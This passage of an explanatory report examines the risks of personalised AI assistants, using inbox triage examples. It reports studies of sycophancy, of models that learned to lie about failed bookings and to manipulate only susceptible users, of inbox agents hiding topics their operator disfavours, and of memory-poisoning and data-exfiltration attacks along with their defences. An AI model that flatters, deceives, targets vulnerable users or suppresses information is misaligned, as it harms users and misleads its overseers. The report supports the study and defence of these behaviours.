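The evidence for the overall effect on polarisation is modest. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and if these were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one result this strong would be 40 per cent. Levy and Piccardi found effects of similar size, which makes the result more convincing. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a change to the platforms might have a larger effect.

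### From a feed to an inbox

These experiments tested feeds and video recommendations, not assistants that sort mail or answer questions. An inbox assistant could narrow what a user sees much more than a feed does. On Facebook and X, the ranking mostly changed the share of each kind of post by a few percentage points, and users could keep scrolling. Suppose 20 of Tomas's 100 messages come from people who disagree with his view of the steel market, and the assistant scores each of them slightly below the rest. A ranked inbox would still contain all 20, but a morning briefing of the five highest-scoring messages would contain none. An AI search tool that writes a single answer can leave out sources in the same way, and the reader may never learn which ones.

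The finding that narrower feeds had little effect on political attitudes is also not very reassuring about email, because in triage the narrowing itself is often the harm. A bad ranking can harm Ruth without changing any of her beliefs if it makes her miss a single notice that the school is closing early. However, most of her mail comes from people and organisations that already have some connection with her, so an assistant has less opportunity than X's algorithm to fill her day with provocative posts by strangers.

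Stated preferences could cause trouble in an inbox too. If Tomas tells his assistant to put customer complaints last, following that instruction could hide the first signs of a faulty product. The remedy that Stray and colleagues tested suggests that the assistant could keep his order but reserve one place in the briefing for something it would normally leave out. He might find the briefing slightly less pleasant to read, as the people shown added news did.

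The asymmetry on X suggests that turning off personalisation may not restore what a user has lost. If Tomas cancels three newsletters because his assistant kept ranking them low, switching to a chronological inbox will not resubscribe him. The right to an unprofiled feed under the EU's Digital Services Act would not help him either, because the Act does not count ordinary email as an online platform.

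## Stress tests for flattery, manipulation and attacks on profiles

A personalised assistant can harm its user without hiding anything if it is sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Suppose Tomas asks whether he can ignore a customer's complaint, and the assistant knows that he dislikes dealing with complaints. If it says yes because he would like that answer, it is being sycophantic. Sycophancy is harder to measure in a personal assistant than in a shared model, because a personal assistant should adapt to its user, and the user is often right.

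### Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable?

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real people's conversations. For two weeks, 38 students put their usual questions to the researchers' chatbot, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The accounts came from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a short memory profile extracted from that history.

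| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. They did not test the instruction without a profile, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Llama 4 Scout's answers also became 15 points more sycophantic after conversations unrelated to the user, so personalisation may have little to do with much of its 25-point rise.

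Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and recorded beforehand whether each claim was wrong, contested or impossible to verify. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long technical conversation lowered the rate by 1.5 points. When the technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.9 points.

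The distance matters for email triage because assistants with memory usually put their notes about the user right beside the email they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction. An inbox assistant could first check without the profile whether a message is fraudulent or contains a real deadline, then use the profile only to rank it.

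The size of the effect differs greatly between the two studies. Jain and colleagues used stories in which the user was always at fault, and their profiles came with an instruction to personalise. The models also differed. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus, among the newer ones, hardly changed, so knowing the user does not seem to make flattery unavoidable.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that an explicit profile influences answers more than other kinds of context, but that most sycophancy appeared with nearly any profile. Only 5.5 per cent of cases were limited to a quarter or fewer of the personas. This seems to conflict with the finding that somebody else's profile has little effect. One possible explanation is that some questions lead to flattery whoever asks them, even when the model has no profile.

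Memory also allows a new kind of sycophancy, in which the assistant confirms a memory it does not have. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes this in its tests. If Tomas says, "I told you to skip complaints, didn't I?", a compliant assistant might agree and start following an instruction he never gave.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Pooled preference training explains less of models' flattery than one might expect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. They did not train models on the data, so even these small differences might grow during tuning.

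Training on user feedback creates a stronger incentive to manipulate, because the model can influence the people who rate it. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The model learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through and, in simulated therapy conversations, to encourage harmful behaviour in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded this, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and gave everyone else ordinary advice.

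A little algebra shows why telling users apart matters so much. Suppose manipulating a susceptible user gains g units of approval and trying it on anybody else loses l. Let q be the share of users who are susceptible, t the fraction of them whom the model manipulates, and f the fraction of other users on whom it tries the same thing. Manipulation raises total approval when

q × t × g > (1 − q) × f × l

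If q is 0.02 and g equals l, manipulation gains approval overall only when t is more than 49 times f. A model that cannot tell users apart has t equal to f, so it loses approval when it tries to manipulate them. A profile can help the model tell users apart, and Williams and colleagues expect adapters trained on individual users to make the problem worse.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety data, even until it made up 75 per cent of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. When another model filtered out bad conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but instead learned to talk users out of making them. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the trained model and the original. However, language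 models simulated all the users, so the experiment does not show how many real people would reward such treatment.

Live systems have since shown milder versions of the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped weaken the signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had overruled expert testers who thought something felt slightly off, because its behaviour tests looked good and trial users liked the model. The company says memory made the flattery worse in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised more personalisation features to give users greater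 control.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live trial at Meta, which trained a model partly to attract "love" reactions. The most heavily trained version got 28 per cent more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. It had also learned to say affectionate goodbyes, which attract love reactions. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, and some conversations ended for no reason. The reward model predicted reactions well, as its scores for ten earlier versions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in real reactions, but reactions are a poor measure of helpfulness.

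Meta trained on users' pooled reactions, and neither company reported manipulation aimed at particular users. Manipulation that affected only one user in fifty would be unlikely to show up in averages over a whole user base.

### An inbox agent under pressure to hide a topic

The company that runs an assistant may have reasons to keep some messages from the user. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested what six models would do in that situation. Each model sorted a 20-message inbox for Alex, a fictional product manager, by forwarding each message, flagging it as urgent, drafting a reply or archiving it. The instructions mentioned a topic the company was concerned about, either billing complaints or a competitor's product. In the version with the strongest incentive, the model was told that messages on this topic would count against its performance.

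The researchers calculated how often the agent archived, or merely drafted a reply to, messages on the topic that Alex needed to see. They then subtracted the rate for other messages he needed to see. If an agent does this to three of four important complaints and one of ten other important messages, its suppression rate is 0.75 − 0.10, or 0.65. The researchers also varied the instructions in five steps, from a ban on letting the topic affect decisions to express permission to hide messages about it. They ran 1,080 trials in all.

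With permission, Llama 3.3 70B had an average suppression rate of 0.72 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 0.25, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 in between. When the agent also had the strongest incentive and eight messages on the topic, Grok's rate reached 0.94, and Gemini's and Llama's reached 0.81. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at zero in nearly every condition. GPT-5.5 also stayed near zero with permission, but reached 0.06 when the instructions only suggested handling the topic quietly. Under the ban, Llama's rate was still 0.20, while the other five models stayed below 0.06.

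The highest rates therefore come mostly from models doing what the company allowed, against the user's interests. Zaman and colleagues conclude that performance incentives stated only in words have almost no effect. This is roughly true on average, but for Gemini and Grok, the incentive mattered about as much as the wording of the permission.

The test has other limitations. It used only six hand-written inboxes, some with just two important messages on the topic. A drafted reply is not hidden if Alex reads his drafts. The paper's appendix also lists GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 as the software behind the models it calls GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it is unclear which versions were tested. But the danger is real, because Alex would probably never learn what he had missed unless he checked a random sample of his archived mail.

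### False entries planted in memory

Ruth's assistant also reads email from strangers, who normally can't edit her profile. If it saves a false claim from one of those emails as a fact about Ruth, or as one of her instructions, that one email can affect its decisions for months. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested whether false entries could be planted in the memory of five kinds of agent acting as email and calendar assistants. The agents stored the false entries about 98 per cent of the time, and the entries later changed their behaviour about 60 per cent of the time. In *MemPoison* (2026), planted entries moved 55 to 67 per cent of answers towards what the attacker wanted. The same models completed 91 to 97 per cent of their tasks correctly without planted entries, so good everyday performance does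 not show that a memory is safe.

Attack success rates depend on the test conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier claim of more than 95 per cent success at planting entries in memory came largely from idealised conditions. An assistant with years of genuine notes might retrieve a planted one less often.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks false memory entries through sequences of up to 60 tasks. All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees, and attacks adapted to a particular system worked better. The paper distinguishes between an original entry that persists and the copies an agent makes when it acts on that entry and records what it did. If Ruth finds and deletes the original, the copies can still mislead her assistant.

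Defences that inspect an entry's content help only partly. In *MemPoison*, a filter for unusual entries reduced the share of corrupted answers to 43 per cent, and cleaning the memory reduced it to 27 per cent. Torres and colleagues combined rules about what to save with a check on every entry the agent retrieves. They report that this sharply reduced the attack's success with little loss of usefulness.

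*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a defence based on where each memory came from. Each memory keeps a permanent link to its origin, and information from an untrusted source cannot authorise a consequential action unless something trusted has raised its status. In tests across eight models and four published attacks, the defence blocked all 1,152 attempts, while 38.2 per cent succeeded against undefended agents. Agents completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks both with and without the defence. The absence of successful attacks in 1,152 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent for these attacks.

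A rule based on where information comes from works for Ruth's instructions, since only she should be able to say that invoices come first. It is harder to apply to facts, because Ruth has to learn from the school that it is closing early. A reasonable compromise would let an outside message affect its own ranking but never create a standing rule for later mail.

### Messages written to win priority

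Senders can also gain influence without changing the memory, by making their messages look important. Suppose 10 per cent of Ruth's mail is important, and the word "urgent" appears in 40 per cent of important messages and 4 per cent of other messages. A message containing the word then has a 53 per cent chance of being important. If marketers start using the word so often that it appears in 40 per cent of unimportant messages too, the chance falls to 10 per cent and the word no longer helps the assistant identify important mail.

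Spammers have long exploited this weakness. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek found that adding 150 or fewer harmless words got half of the blocked spam past two common types of filter. If the attacker could first test messages against the filter, 30 words were enough. A modern language model should be harder to fool with irrelevant words than these filters, but a convincing false deadline may influence it more.

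Personalisation offers some protection, because a phrase that gets a message prioritised in Ruth's inbox may have no effect in Tomas's. Gmail's Priority Inbox also relied on the history of past contact, which a sender cannot create with a new message. The protection is weaker against people who know the user. Torres et al. distinguish outsiders from colleagues and suppliers, who can write more convincing messages because they know names, projects and working habits.

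### Private facts in the wrong hands

A profile can reveal sensitive facts that nobody entered in it. Gârbacea notes that systems can infer political views or health conditions from apparently harmless preferences. Jain and colleagues had models guess participants' politics from two weeks of ordinary questions. GPT-4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71 per cent of participants and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45 per cent.

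An attacker can also question an assistant about what it remembers. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) used 30 requests to recover 50 of the 200 past queries stored by a medical-records agent. Keeping a separate memory for each user prevents one user from extracting another's data this way. It doesn't protect Ruth if her assistant answers her mail, because a correspondent could question it too.

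Adapters also leak information about their training data, as updates from phones do in federated learning. In *LoRA-Leak* (2025), Ran, He and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which texts a developer had used to train an adapter. Their best method scored 0.775 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker with Ruth's adapter and a copy of an email could therefore guess better than chance whether she had received it. Reconstructing an email the attacker has never seen is harder.

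Poisoned memories can also make an assistant send private data to the attacker. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* tested one such attack, which succeeded 78.5 per cent of the time without a defence and 43.8 per cent of the time when a model judged the content. Checking where the destination address came from stopped every attempt.

An assistant can leak personal facts without being attacked. It might tell a supplier that Ruth is paying late because her daughter is ill, which would be appropriate in a message to the school but is none of the supplier's business. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented users whose memories held many personal facts, each suitable for some tasks and not for others. The worst model disclosed up to 69 per cent of the facts it should have withheld. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1 per cent after one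 task to 9.6 per cent after 40, and reached 25.1 per cent when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. Telling models to be careful about privacy tended to make them share everything or nothing. A safer design would select the facts that suit the recipient and give the model only those.

### Do profiles make persuasion stronger?

The assistant's operator, or someone else who obtains a user's profile, might use it to persuade that user. Gârbacea warns that a model that knows a person's values, biases and emotional weak points could choose the arguments most likely to persuade them. The results of two 2025 experiments seem to conflict on how much such knowledge helps.

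In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when the opponent was a person without them (95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 161). Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over people was smaller and could have been due to chance.

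Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. Training models to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both methods worked mainly by getting models to present more information, but they also made that information less accurate.

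Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the two figures compare. The 81 per cent figure compares a personalised model with human debaters, so it includes any advantage that GPT-4 has without personal facts. It is also a change in odds, which sounds larger than the equivalent change in probability. For example, 81 per cent higher odds would raise a 50 per cent chance of persuading someone to 64 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised with unpersonalised models, which isolates the effect of personal data, and measured the difference in points on an opinion scale. Their sample was also large enough to estimate a small effect, whereas the debate experiment divided 900 people among several conditions and had a wide margin of error.

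The larger study is therefore the better guide to what a few personal facts add. An unpersonalised model can also learn about people from what they say during the conversation, so a list of facts adds less. Demographic facts were also nearly useless in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test of personal advice, while detailed value profiles made a clear difference. Neither persuasion experiment gave a model months of someone's private messages, so neither shows how persuasive an assistant like Ruth's could become.

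### Bounded personalisation

Gârbacea accepts that personalisation creates risks of manipulation, but she thinks that serving everyone the majority's preferences also imposes values on people, only less visibly. Her proposal is bounded personalisation, in which a system serves the user's preferences only within limits that are the same for everyone. She describes it in words. One way to write it as a constrained objective is

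choose π_i to maximise E[R_i(x, a)]

subject to E[h_k(x, a)] ≤ b_k for every user i and every limit k

Here π_i is how the system chooses a response a in situation x for user i, and R_i is that user's personal reward, as in the theory of shared features and personal weights. Each h_k measures a kind of harm, such as deceiving the user or endangering other people, and b_k is the most of that harm the system may cause on average. The harm measures and limits are the same for every user.

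A limit on dishonesty is stricter than a penalty for it. Suppose a system subtracts 3 points for a dishonest answer, and Tomas likes a flattering lie 4 points more than the truth. The lie still scores one point higher, so the system chooses it. If the limit on dishonesty is zero, the system cannot choose the lie, however much he would enjoy it.

The limit has to hold for every user, because a system that manipulated 2 per cent of its users in every conversation and nobody else would pass a limit of 5 per cent averaged over all users. The model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved roughly this way. Limits for individual users are much harder to check, though. Even an auditor who finds no violations needs about 60 independent conversations with one user to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate for that user is below 5 per cent. Auditors could generate more conversations by testing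 the system with artificial users who have similar profiles.

Gârbacea would leave matters of style to the user and fix the rules on accuracy and safety for everyone. She puts sensitive topics, questions of values and vulnerable users in a middle category that calls for safeguards, including openness about what the system has learned and a way to correct it. She would also add a constraint that keeps exposing users to a variety of views, and she notes that many people would choose this for themselves.

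In triage, the limits have to cover what the assistant omits as well as what it writes. If it leaves a fraud warning out of the morning summary because Ruth never reads such warnings, it has withheld safety information.

Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation and procedures that let people contest the results, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. She also wants independent audits and rights for users to inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. At present, developers make most of these decisions. A written limit does little unless someone measures whether the system stays within it. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy.

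The company that deploys an assistant is a poor choice to set the limits that protect users from it. In the triage test, Alex's protection depended largely on which developer had trained the model, because Claude kept showing him the messages and several other models hid them. Ruth should be able to let her assistant remember a medical condition, but leaving every limit to users has drawbacks too, because a person who welcomes harmful encouragement may be the one most likely to switch off the protection against it.

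Shared limits also bring back the problem that personalisation was meant to solve, because they apply the same setting to everyone. If people voted on how readily an assistant should contradict its user, the median choice might suit most of them but be too weak for the few who are easiest to manipulate.
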